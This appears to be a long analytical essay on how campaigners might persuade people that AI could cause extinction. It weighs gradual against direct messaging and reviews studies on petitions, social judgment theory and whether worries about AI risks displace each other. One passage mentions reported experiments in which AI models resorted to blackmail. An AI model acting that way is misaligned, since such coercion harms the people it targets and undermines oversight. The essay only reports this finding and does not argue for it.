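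Ferguson and colleagues describe two environmental experiments that come closer to measuring attitudes. Truelove and colleagues (2016) induced people to recycle and found that they then expressed more support for a campus green fund. Geng and colleagues (2016) induced people to choose environmentally friendly products, and those people reported stronger intentions to help the environment than people induced to choose conventional ones. Small acts may therefore change what people say they support or intend to do. But someone can come to favor a green fund without becoming more convinced that pollution is harmful.

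Experiments with petitions usually measure a later act. For instance, Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people by email to visit a humanitarian website, where some saw a petition before a request for money. They tested whether the petition affected donations, which doesn't show whether signing made anyone think the cause was more urgent.

Measuring beliefs wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because a survey question can work like another request. If the group that collected a signature then asks the signer whether AI could cause human extinction, the signer may say yes to be agreeable. To separate belief from politeness, researchers would need an interviewer with no apparent connection to the group to ask the question some time later.

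### A petition about AI and children

Suppose someone signs a petition asking lawmakers to keep AI companion chatbots away from children, then hears the core claim two weeks later. Self-perception theory makes two predictions, depending on what signers conclude about themselves. If they conclude that they support good causes, they should be more willing to sign a petition about extinction, but no more convinced that extinction is likely. If they conclude that they are worried about AI, they may listen more carefully to warnings and find them easier to believe. Freedman and Fraser's two petitions worked equally well whatever their topic, which is weak evidence that signers draw the first, more general conclusion.

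Commitment would probably do little to make signers accept the core claim. A signer might find it awkward to argue that AI is harmless, but could consistently reject the core claim, since harm to children doesn't imply that AI could escape human control. A petition stating that companies cannot reliably control what their chatbots do could have more effect, because its signers would have endorsed something much closer to a premise of the core claim. But fewer people might sign it, and many people sign petitions without reading them closely.

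If the organization that collected the signature immediately sends a message about extinction, it recreates the one condition in which Chartrand and colleagues found no increase in compliance. Waiting a few days, or having another group send the second message, should cause less reactance. Those results concern requests for help, though, and a claim about extinction may provoke a different kind of resistance, particularly if signers suspect that the campaign about children was meant to recruit them for something else.

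A petition could still help spread the core claim by making people more willing to hear the argument for it. Suppose the organizers invite people to a talk on extinction risk, and signing the petition first raises attendance from 22% to 39%, in line with the average effect in foot-in-the-door studies. If the talk raises each listener's estimate of the risk by 6 percentage points, as at the Harvard event with Nate Soares, the extra attendance would raise the average estimate among those invited by about one point (0.17 × 6). The attendance and persuasion figures are both probably optimistic. This wouldn't be a gateway effect in the strict sense, because it requires no change in what signers believe about children and AI.

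No published experiment seems to have tested whether signing a petition about a present harm of AI changes belief in the core claim. Researchers would have to randomize who is invited to sign, then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited. If 30% of those invited signed, and signing raised their acceptance of the core claim by 5 points, acceptance in the whole invited group would rise by only 1.5 points, for instance from 27% to 28.5%. Detecting that reliably would take about 14,000 people per group. If the petition were so easy to agree to that 90% signed, about 1,600 per group would be enough, but according to self-perception theory, such an easy act should also change people's views of themselves the least.

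## Small steps or the strongest claim first

Campaigners who argue for the core claim have to decide how strong a claim to open with. Some start close to what people already think and move them a little at a time, because an outlandish claim may put them off altogether. Others state the core claim at once, because they think people can tell when someone is holding back.

### Positions people accept and reject

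The case for small steps draws on social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in their 1961 book *Social Judgment*. The theory treats an attitude as a range of positions. The positions a person finds acceptable are their latitude of acceptance, the ones they object to are their latitude of rejection, and the rest are their latitude of noncommitment. Researchers measure these latitudes by showing people statements ordered from one extreme to the other and asking which they find acceptable and which objectionable.

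A list of statements about AI might run from "AI poses no danger to humanity", through "AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe", to "AI will probably cause human extinction". According to social judgment theory, people see a statement near their own position as closer than it really is, which makes it easier to accept. They see a statement well inside the range they reject as more extreme than it is, and dismiss it. The most persuasive message should therefore be some way from a person's own view but short of the positions they reject. People who care deeply about an issue reject a wider range of positions, so they should be harder to persuade.

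The core claim may not fall in most people's latitude of rejection. Many people have probably never formed a firm view about extinction from AI, and in a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An engineer who has argued for years that AI is just a tool may well reject the claim outright, but someone who has barely thought about it may have no strong objection.

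### Experiments on distance

Hovland, Sherif and O. J. Harvey tested some of these ideas in Oklahoma in the 1950s, soon after voters narrowly decided to keep the state's ban on alcohol. People tended to call a moderate speech against the ban fair if their own views were close to it and biased if their views were far from it. Committed supporters of the ban were also less likely than people with moderate views to move toward the position of a speech against it. But many of the committed supporters came from temperance groups and strict religious colleges, so they differed from the others in much more than their distance from the speech.

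Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko avoided this problem in 1966 by randomly varying the message. Their participants, most of whom believed that people need about eight hours of sleep a night, each read an essay recommending between zero and eight hours. Some thought the writer was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, others the director of a YMCA. The essay changed opinions most when the supposed YMCA director recommended three hours of sleep and when the supposed physiologist recommended one. In a 1963 experiment on judging poetry, Elliot Aronson, Judith Turner and Merrill Carlsmith likewise found that a famous poet could persuade people of opinions further from their own than an unknown student could.

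These results support the idea that a claim can be too extreme, but the limit was surprisingly high. Even the YMCA director was most persuasive with a claim five hours from what people believed. Few people tie their identity to how long they sleep, though, so the limit may be lower on a topic they care about. A campaigner with little authority might need smaller steps than Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award.

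A simple model shows when small steps would help. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how far someone accepts the core claim, and a message at a distance d from their position moves them toward it by:

movement = 0.3 × d × (1 − d/100)

The message has its largest effect, 7.5 points, when it is 50 points away, and a smaller effect when it is closer or farther. The table compares two campaigns. One sends a mild message at 50 and then a strong one at 90, and the other sends the strong message twice.

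| Starting position | After mild, then strong | After strong twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.1 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

Starting with the mild message works slightly better for the skeptic and considerably worse for the person who is already halfway there, who learns nothing from it. Most of the skeptic's benefit comes from the mild message's own effect, not from a gateway. The strong message moves the skeptic 5.9 points after the mild one and 4.8 points without it, so the mild message adds only about one point to the strong message's effect. These numbers depend on the invented curve. If people always moved the same fraction of the way toward a message, the strong message would work better for everyone.

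The model also requires the two messages to be about the same thing. "AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe" is a weaker version of the core claim, so someone who accepts it has already moved part of the way. "AI threatens jobs" is a different claim, and accepting it may not bring a person any closer to the core claim.

### Varela's method

In the 1971 book *Psychological Solutions to Social Problems*, the Uruguayan applied psychologist Jacobo Varela turned social judgment theory into a procedure. The persuader first finds out which statements a person accepts and rejects, then ranks the rejected ones by how strongly the person objects. The persuader starts with the statement the person objects to least and moves to the next only when the person agrees. Each agreement is supposed to widen the person's latitude of acceptance enough that they can be persuaded of the next statement.

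Varela also used reactance, people's resistance to pressure. The persuader may overstate the opposite view so that the other person objects and argues for the statement the persuader wanted them to accept. Someone who later noticed this might reasonably feel tricked.

The evidence for the method is mostly Varela's own accounts of cases in which it worked, many from sales and management. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those people would have agreed after a single frank conversation. It also isn't clear which part of the method persuaded them, since a persuader who listens carefully to objections may do well regardless of the order of the statements. And a campaign that runs the same advertisement for millions of people can't adapt each step to the person watching.

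Few large experiments vary the strength of a claim. In the 27-country climate experiment, adding the stronger claim that climate change is a crisis made no measurable difference, but participants read only one message rather than a series.

### Asking for too much first

Compliance research might seem to support starting with the strongest claim. In the door-in-the-face technique, people who refuse a very large request become more likely to agree to a smaller one, the reverse of the foot-in-the-door sequence. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) tested this by asking students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counseling juvenile delinquents. When the students refused, the requester asked them to take a group of delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed. Only 17% agreed when the zoo trip was the only request,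 and 25% when the requester described both options and then asked for the zoo trip. Each group had just 24 people, but Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates of agreement.

The average effect is much smaller. A 2012 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and agreeing to the second request, across 78 comparisons. This is like raising agreement from 44% to 56%. In the 39 comparisons that measured whether people did what the requester asked, the correlation was 0.052 and not statistically significant. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 for agreement across 89 comparisons and 0.08 for what people did across 53, both significant. The effect on what people did was larger in more recent studies.

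Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect as an exchange of concessions. The requester gives up the large request, and the other person feels they should give something up in return. This explanation doesn't transfer well to beliefs. A campaigner who retreats from "AI could cause extinction" to "AI threatens jobs" hasn't done the listener a favor, and the listener can't decide to find the second claim more likely in return.

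Even if door-in-the-face did work on beliefs, starting with the core claim would make people more willing to accept a milder claim, because the technique makes people more likely to accept the smaller request. That could help someone who wants safety audits and opens by demanding a worldwide halt to AI development, but not someone who wants people to believe the core claim.

### The case for directness

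People who argue for directness rely on a different idea, that listeners judge whether speakers mean what they say. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares thinks people pick up on social cues, so they will treat the danger as shameful to believe in if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He uses "cowardice" to describe what people say rather than their tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

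In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares gave examples of direct and evasive statements. A direct one is that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death, if the speaker believes it. Saying it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons is evasive when the speaker is mainly worried about superintelligence. Telling people to care about a tiny chance of disaster is also evasive if the speaker thinks the chance is large. Another participant pointed out that people often hear this kind of argument and have learned to ignore it.

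Soares uses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to show how a mild proposal can undermine a serious warning. Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A listener might wonder why supporters who thought AI could kill everyone were asking for reports. Soares notes that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a threat to competition, as if AI were an ordinary industry. But a friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

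MIRI had already adopted directness as a policy in its 2024 communications strategy, for three reasons. Many other organizations were watering down their message. Audiences were tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which it thinks they will do only if they understand the full danger. This last reason is about policy as much as persuasion, because a gateway belief that led people only to support safety reports would be enough for some campaigns but not for MIRI.

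Directness also limits how alarming a message can be. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, MIRI wants to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. By this standard, someone who puts the risk at 5% should say so, even if a higher number would be more persuasive.

Soares's main evidence comes from private conversations and endorsements. At one dinner, guests made cautious remarks to an elected official about AI helping Iran build nuclear material, and the official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential people will accept a blunt version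 of the core claim, but they don't show that a milder version would have persuaded fewer of them.

A larger set of cases comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians directly about extinction risk. Its strategist reported in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and that 112 had backed its campaign. The strategist describes persuasion as the easy part, because most lawmakers have never heard the argument and care about extinction once they hear it. Social judgment theory offers a similar explanation, since people who have never considered a claim are unlikely to have a settled objection to it.

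A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 signatories. The critic looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Signing a statement commits a politician to little, so the 112 signatures are stronger evidence that the core claim doesn't scare politicians away than that it has become one of their priorities.

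### The cost of a hidden motive

The moral objection to starting with a milder claim is that it can be deceptive. A campaigner who talks about jobs but worries mainly about extinction misleads people about their motives, even if nothing they say is false. Soares adds a practical objection, that listeners may notice something is off, or feel misled when the same person returns a year later to talk about extinction.

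A 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken supports part of this. Students read a politician's speech in favor of environmental protection. It persuaded them more when they thought the audience had been pro-business than when they thought it had been environmentalist, apparently because the speech then seemed more sincere. Stating an unwelcome view can therefore add to a speaker's credibility, although an AI campaigner who talks about extinction may seem to be saying what people expect.

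Campaigning on a smaller issue first can create distrust. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before concentrating on extinction risk. A commenter on the strategist's essay called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected bad faith, guessing that the real aim was to slow down AI. The strategist denied that it was misleading. The commenter also worries about extinction, so even a sympathetic listener may distrust a group that changes its subject.

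Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how many people find out. As an invented example, suppose that starting with jobs raises later acceptance of the core claim by 5 points among people who never learn of the campaigner's motive, and lowers it by 10 points among those who do. The tactic then lowers acceptance overall if more than 5/(5 + 10), or a third, of people find out. They could plausibly do so, since campaigners discuss their strategies on public forums.

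The objection doesn't apply to people who are sincerely worried about present harms, or who say openly that they have a larger concern. A speaker could begin, "I'm most worried about losing control of AI, but let's start with what it already does." Knowing where the argument was going might put some listeners off, but they would have no hidden motive to discover later.

### The gradualist reply

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, argues that the public will act on harms that are close and specific. Its author bets that people who start paying attention to one harm will go on to learn about others, which would be a gateway effect. For example, a parent worried about AI companions may learn why developers can't make them reliably safe for children, and then wonder about AI used elsewhere.

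The essay gives evidence that present harms attract more support. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the comparison is weak evidence of which issue people care about more. Extinction messages have also ranked low in tests of which AI harms make people willing to act.

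A narrow concern can lead to a broad law. In Britain, concern about children helped produce the Online Safety Act after 14-year-old Molly Russell died and her father spoke publicly about the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The Act now covers much more than the original problem, but ministers and regulators can extend a law without voters coming to believe anything new.

In the discussion under Soares's essay, an organizer who had spent about a year at PauseAI described trying the gradual approach and giving it up. The organizer had expected people to join for any reason and come to worry about extinction later, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral arguments. The organizer persuaded an 80,000-member Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI" to share PauseAI's material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted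 little attention. These attempts failed at recruitment, so they don't show whether artists who joined would have come to worry about extinction. The artists may have preferred a group whose main concern was art.

The two camps disagree less when they are talking about different audiences. The founder's essay praises ControlAI's success with lawmakers and recommends raising present harms only to mobilize the public. Timing may matter too. In replies to *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, someone who helped write a report on AI in 2023 recalled that words like "extinction" met strong resistance then and could be counterproductive, but thought this was no longer true by 2025. Another participant credited the change almost entirely to more capable AI. If so, blunt messages would have had some of their recent success whatever campaigners had said earlier.

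The same participant also suggested saying everything plainly but marking which parts are easier to accept. For instance, it takes less persuasion to convince people that AI matters enormously than that an AI might want their resources. People also find it annoying when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious. This approach is close to what social judgment theory recommends, and it doesn't require the speaker to hide anything.

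### What happens after a direct warning

At the Harvard event, Soares presented a blunt version of the core claim to a live audience, whose average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points. According to Kestin and Soares, the talk took about 13 minutes and was followed by a 35-minute conversation with Kestin and questions from the audience. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

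Newcomers moved furthest toward the claim, though they should have reacted worst if blunt claims put off people who haven't heard them before. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence in their answers also rose most, while the few self-described experts hardly moved. The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't simply have more room to move. They may have had fewer settled objections, as social judgment theory suggests, or experts may already have taken the arguments into account.

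Without a control group, the study can't show how much of this the event caused, and Kestin and Soares don't list that among its limitations. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may give the answer that person seems to want, even anonymously. The survey asked about prior familiarity only afterward, so people who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they hadn't known much before. The answer choices were also coarse, with one step in the middle of the scale counting as 20 points.

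The audience was also unusually receptive. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its claim was probably outside their latitude of rejection, and their average starting estimate was already about 50%. In the model above, one strong message moves someone who starts at 50 by 7.2 points and someone who starts at 10 by 4.8 points.

A study of a broader group provides less direct evidence. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton's warnings and a report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

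Readers came away thinking AI was worse for society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and had less faith in safety testing. Their agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

That fall probably comes from the questions. Before reading, participants rated fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterward they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement would be expected to drop even if nobody changed their mind, and it dropped further among people who read neutral articles:

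| Reading packet | Change in agreement about loss of control |
|---|---|
| Doomsday | −0.14 |
| Language models, two versions | −0.29 and −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, two versions | −0.69 and −0.75 |

Hou and colleagues did not test the Doomsday packet against the others on this question, but they assigned the packets at random, so the comparison is fair. Agreement held up about 0.2 points better among Doomsday readers than among people who read about language models, and about 0.6 points better than among people who read about recommendation systems. The packet therefore probably raised belief in loss of control. The size of the effect is uncertain, because reading about shopping and film recommendations may have made AI seem more harmless than usual.

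The packet tested more than directness, because the blackmail experiments are evidence for the milder claim that AI systems already misbehave. Most people who come across a warning about extinction can also stop reading after the first sentence, whereas participants earned $16.50 for the task, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

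## Whether worry about one AI risk displaces worry about another

Worries about different AI risks may compete with one another, whichever risk campaigners raise first. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is the distraction argument, that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money away from harms AI already causes. Campaigners who start with present harms may likewise draw attention and money away from catastrophic risks.

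### How a milder worry could get in the way

The psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. If this applies to AI, a parent who starts to worry about chatbots should worry less about humans losing control of AI.

A small remedy for a milder AI risk may also reduce worry about larger ones. Someone who learns about deepfakes and then sees lawmakers ban them may feel that the government has dealt with AI. This differs from moral licensing because the person has done no good deed and just thinks the problem has shrunk.

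The milder belief could also narrow what people take "AI risk" to mean. Someone who first reads the phrase in a story about biased hiring software may understand later warnings about AI risk as warnings about bias. They could then agree that AI is risky without accepting that it could cause a catastrophe.

These processes would show up in different measurements. If worry is limited, people should rate extinction as less worrying after reading about jobs. If a small remedy reassures them, they should want less done about AI, though they may still think extinction is possible. If the meaning of "AI risk" narrows, they would mention extinction less often when asked an open question about AI's dangers, but their answers might not change when a survey names extinction explicitly.

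### Climate worry during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine

Most research on the finite pool of worry hypothesis is about climate change. Some studies found that concern about climate change fell during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, as the hypothesis predicts. COVID-19 was a harder test because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks.

In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, when the UK was still in a relatively strict lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by an average of 0.10 points on a five-point scale (0.09 SD). People also became very slightly more convinced that climate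 change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

What people talked about changed far more. Among tweets with a UK location, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Pandemic tweets could not have caused this just by increasing the total, because tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of it and would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. But lockdowns stopped the school strikes and mass protests that had kept climate change in the news in 2019, so people may have had less climate news to tweet about.

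In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The two worries tended to rise together. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

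Studies of social media can easily confuse talking less about a risk with worrying less about it. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* linked higher numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. Stony Brook Medicine's announcement, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, treats this as a fall in concern, but people can stop tweeting about something that still worries them. The announcement also reports that climate tweets expressed less fear and anger when cases and deaths were higher. This is better evidence of lower concern, though different people may have been tweeting.

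*The politics of intersecting crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2022) compared Canadians in places with more and fewer COVID-19 cases. Local cases had no detectable effect on how important people thought climate change was, in a study that could detect effects of about 0.2 SD. However, if the pandemic had lowered concern by the same amount everywhere in Canada, the study would have missed the fall, because its statistical model would have attributed it to the date.

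The war in Ukraine is a more extreme case. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the fall of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. If worry were a finite pool, the people most affected by the war should have been less concerned about the weather, not more. But the survey questioned people only once, and those who chose the highest answer about the war may tend to give high answers generally.

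Some evidence supports the hypothesis that worry about one risk displaces worry about another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and an experiment by Genschel and colleagues. In the experiment, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. This comparison closely resembles a campaigner's choice about whether to bring up a second issue, but Genschel and colleagues measured support for policies, not worry.

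People can also pay less attention to a threat while worrying about it more. Someone might rate their worry about extinction at 6 out of 10 and about job losses at 5, then read an article about layoffs that raises these to 6.5 and 8. They now worry slightly more about extinction, but if a pollster asks for their biggest concern about AI, they will say jobs instead. A researcher who asks for separate ratings would miss this kind of displacement. It would matter to campaigners, though, since so few Americans bring up AI unprompted.

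Worry should spread more easily between two AI risks than between COVID-19 and climate change, because the AI risks come from the same technology. In four surveys, Bergquist and colleagues randomly assigned some people to read that climate change resembles COVID-19 because both grow exponentially and respond best to early action. On average, this raised worry about climate change by 0.085 SD compared with reading only about COVID-19. The effect is small and wasn't significant in every survey, but it suggests that pointing out a similarity between two threats can lead people who worry about one to worry more about the other.

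### Small remedies and support for large ones

The evidence that small remedies weaken support for large ones comes mainly from energy policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on a carbon tax and a "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. The nudge would enroll households in green energy unless they opted out. People supported the carbon tax less when the nudge was also on offer, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking.

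Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much. They found that support for the tax did not fall when they corrected these impressions by disclosing how little the nudge would achieve and making the tax seem less costly, and people still supported the nudge.

A milder AI policy could weaken support for a stronger one if people believe both address the same problem. Green energy defaults and carbon taxes both cut emissions, so people who overestimate how much the default cuts them have a reason to want the tax less. Keeping children away from companion chatbots does nothing to keep advanced AI under human control, and people who understand this have no reason to want less done about extinction. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety reports looks like a partial solution to the problem of controlling advanced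 AI, so it seems more likely than a child-protection law to weaken support for a halt to AI development.

People who think of "AI risk" as a single problem may not make that distinction, so narrowing and false reassurance could combine. A campaigner could try the remedy that worked for the carbon tax by saying that a chatbot law will not deal with loss of control. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI policies.

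Combining measures for separate problems can also increase support. Bergquist and colleagues asked Americans and Canadians to choose between hypothetical COVID-19 relief packages. Including the most popular climate measures raised support for a package by 12 points in the United States and 14 in Canada on a 100-point scale. People had no reason to see clean energy as a substitute for help for businesses.

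The carbon tax experiments measured support for a policy, and someone who stops supporting the tax may still be just as sure that the climate is warming. If the same is true of AI risk, a mild law would reduce demand for action without changing belief in the core claim. Nate Soares's complaint about SB 1047 was instead that a mild bill can make a serious warning less believable.

### What headlines about catastrophe do to other worries

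*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument directly in three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three ran between February and June 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

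Participants in three of the groups each saw five headlines, with a few lines of text under each. The headlines were all about existential threats from AI in one group, its immediate risks in another, and its benefits in the third. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

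Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

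The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines. The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and without the correction some would look significant by luck.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Corrected P-value |
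|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
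| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm but did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms went up, although only one was clearly significant after correction. On the five-point scale, the rating for immediate harm rose 64% as much as the rating for existential harm in Study 1 and 48% as much in Study 3. This is a lot of spillover compared with Coppock and Green's experiments on political opinions, where there was almost none.

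The exception is Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. If real, this fall would support a version of the distraction argument in which bias and misinformation seem just as likely as before but trivial next to extinction. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.4 points for the effect in Study 3, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two studies also differed in ways that could affect the result. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them.

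Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them. But the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects AI to cause extinction in twenty years could give a low answer while being very worried. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't show the difference, or perhaps people were picturing something milder than extinction.

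In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a fair summary of how reading five headlines affects ratings given in the same survey. It does not rule out distraction after months of news coverage, or among people who join one camp and come to see the other as a rival.

### From present harms to catastrophe

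A gateway runs in the other direction, from present harms to catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi collected data on how immediate-risk headlines affected ratings of existential risk, but the main text of their article gives no estimate or test of this effect. A figure plots the ratings of all four groups in Study 3. The dataset is public, so anyone could run the comparison.

The effect in the other direction might differ from the published one. An AI powerful enough to cause extinction could presumably also spread misinformation, so someone who comes to believe in the extinction risk has good reason to believe in the misinformation risk too. AI's ability to spread misinformation is much weaker evidence that it could cause extinction.

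In an invented example, a person gives present harms an 80% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance, and is certain that a catastrophe would involve the present harms. By the total probability formula, raising their belief in catastrophe by 10 points should raise their belief in present harms by about 2.2 points, while raising their belief in present harms by 10 points should raise their belief in catastrophe by only about 1.3. Both effects are positive, so a consistent reasoner would show a weak gateway and no displacement.

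The spillover that Hoes and Gilardi found looks too large to come from this kind of reasoning, although ratings and probabilities aren't directly comparable. A general reaction, such as coming to see AI as sinister, would explain it better. Headlines about immediate harms could produce the same reaction, but people already rate those harms highly, so they may learn little from the headlines.

A null result in the public data would not rule out an effect. Judging by the precision of the other results, Study 3 could reliably detect only changes of about 0.15 points or more on the five-point scale. If headlines about immediate risks raised ratings of those risks by 0.2 points and half of that carried over to existential risk, the effect on existential risk ratings would be 0.1 points, which the study could easily miss.

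Another experiment tested how reading about AI's present harms affects wider attitudes to AI. In May 2024, American researchers gave about 3,000 people a brief definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. The negative version described harms to jobs, health care, public safety and education, including a warning that students might no longer learn to write. The positive version covered the same subjects optimistically.

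On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas of life by 0.80 points and their support for developing AI further by 0.67, and raised their support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, but did not reduce support for regulation. An article of a few hundred words may change opinions much more than a single sentence does. In an earlier experiment with very short messages and images, 55% of people who saw a negative message supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw none.

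The negative article also changed attitudes that had little to do with jobs or schools. Readers agreed more strongly that scientists should understand every problem AI might cause before releasing more applications (by 0.31 points) and that science replaces old problems with new ones (by 0.22 points). So worry about particular harms spread to a general caution about technology. That caution could make people more receptive to claims of catastrophic AI risk, or less willing to trust the scientists who make them. The researchers did not ask about extinction or loss of control.

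The comparisons with the control group are also less reliable because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. People in the control group had no article to read, so impatient participants stayed in that group but not in the other two. This can't explain why the two articles moved people in opposite directions, since the cutoff applied to both article groups.

There seems to be no published replication of either 2026 experiment, and no published estimate of how an article about present harms affects belief in the core claim.

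### Worrying about both but fixing only one

The obvious reading of Hoes and Gilardi's result is that worries about AI reinforce each other. Hearing a new reason to fear something does not usually make the old reasons less frightening. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of many claims about AI catastrophe, publicly responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had already changed his mind more than a year earlier.

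Even if learning about present harms makes people more worried about AI in general, it may lead them to prefer solutions that don't address the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks the main problem with AI is racial bias will want developers to remove the bias, and may be happy for them to build a more powerful system once the current one passes a test for it. Fixing each harm separately could make it easier to keep building systems that nobody can control.

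Halting the development of more powerful AI to prevent extinction would also address other worries, because it would slow job losses and give people more time to deal with misinformation, but removing biased text from training data would offer almost nothing to someone worried about extinction. How much these worries compete therefore depends on the policy. Outside inspections, legal liability for developers and a reliable way of shutting systems down would plausibly help with both extinction risk and the other harms.

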